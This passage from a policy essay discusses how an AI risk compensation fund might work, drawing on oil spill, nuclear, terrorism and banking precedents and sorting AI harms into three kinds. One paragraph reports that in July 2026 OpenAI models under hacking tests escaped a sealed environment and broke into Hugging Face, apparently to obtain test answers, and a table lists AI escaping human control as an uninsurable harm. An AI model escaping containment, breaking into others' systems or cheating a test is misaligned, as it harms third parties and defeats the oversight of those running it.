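A fund can pay without settling these questions, as the oil spill fund does when nobody can find the spiller. An AI fund could compensate a hospital for an attack without identifying the model, if legislators were willing to make domestic developers pay for harm that foreign models caused. That seems defensible for a modest fund but much less so for a large one, whose levies would give foreign competitors a significant cost advantage.

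Prevention avoids the problem. The NCSC said good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A fund that helped hospitals and water companies fix their computers would protect them whichever model the attackers used.

### Years to build, months to change

Hazard funds have usually taken years to start working. Congress created the oil spill fund in 1986, but its tax did not begin until 1990, and European law gave banks eight years to fill their resolution fund.

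Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 500-fold in three years. The trend may not last, but even a much slower one would make a fixed rate or threshold out of date. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defenses within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). CSIS cites an estimate that attackers took more than two years to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018 and now take about 10 hours.

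However, a fund does not have to be full on the day of a disaster. A retrospective premium needs only a law and members who can pay, and the FDIC showed in 2023 that a government can borrow, pay people immediately and bill the industry later. Congress could also let an agency change the rates and thresholds, as the FDIC does for banks.

Agreeing on the law takes the longest. Congress acted on terrorism insurance only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and needed about 14 months to pass the program, which was quick for a hazard fund. The loss of coverage in the meantime disrupted construction and aviation.

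### Paying for permission

Some people would object to an AI risk fund even if it were large, quick and accurately priced. Developers who pay for the danger they create may seem to have bought the right to create it. Tran also questions why the public should back the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good.

American nuclear operators' shared coverage came with a limit on their liability, and German utilities paid a surcharge to end their liability for nuclear waste. These precedents give some reason to suspect that AI developers might offer to pay into a fund if Congress agreed to cap what victims could claim.

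Legislators could refuse that trade. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes without limiting damages. It would also cancel contracts that shift this liability to customers and leave victims free to bring any other claim the law allows. Legislators could add a levy to such a law, just as Superfund combined taxes with liability for polluters. Developers already take these risks without paying a levy, so charging one would not by itself permit anything new.

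The objection is stronger when the risk is extinction. Someone who thinks a model has a real chance of killing everyone will want the government to stop the developer, not collect $3.4 billion and let it continue. A levy is no help in deciding which models a government should allow. It may also make a ban less likely if other programs come to depend on the money.

### Three kinds of AI harm

These objections matter more for some AI harms than for others. Tran sorts risks by complexity and response time, which puts reactor accidents among the simpler, slower risks and financial crises among the complex, fast ones. For a fund, it is more useful to sort risks by whether anyone can trace the harm to a developer and whether that developer or its industry could pay.

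| The harm resembles | Example | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| An oil spill | An AI agent breaks into another company's systems | The developer, after a fund pays first |
| A reactor accident | A flaw in a widely used model shuts down hospitals and payment systems | The developer, then the industry, then the government |
| Nothing insured so far | AI helps someone start a pandemic, or escapes human control | Taxpayers, or nobody |

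The first kind has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment when the models escaped to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI acknowledged its models were responsible. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models did and $100 million of computing power for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the case. OpenAI was known to be the source and could afford to pay, so the main gaps were a clear duty to pay and someone to advance the money. Attacks with open-weight models are more like spills from an unidentified ship, and a fund would probably have to bear those costs itself.

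If the same models had broken into a power company and caused a long blackout, the losses could have reached tens of billions of dollars. Such a blackout would be closer to a reactor accident, which is rare, costly and traceable to one operator. Layers of insurance, industry payments and government money suit this kind of harm.

A pandemic on the scale of the coronavirus would cost $16 trillion, 800 times what a $20 billion pool could pay. Governments would have to borrow to help the survivors, as they did in 2020. Some slow harms, such as the loss of reliable public information, also belong in the third group. They may never produce an event that triggers a payment, and no one could determine how much each developer owed.
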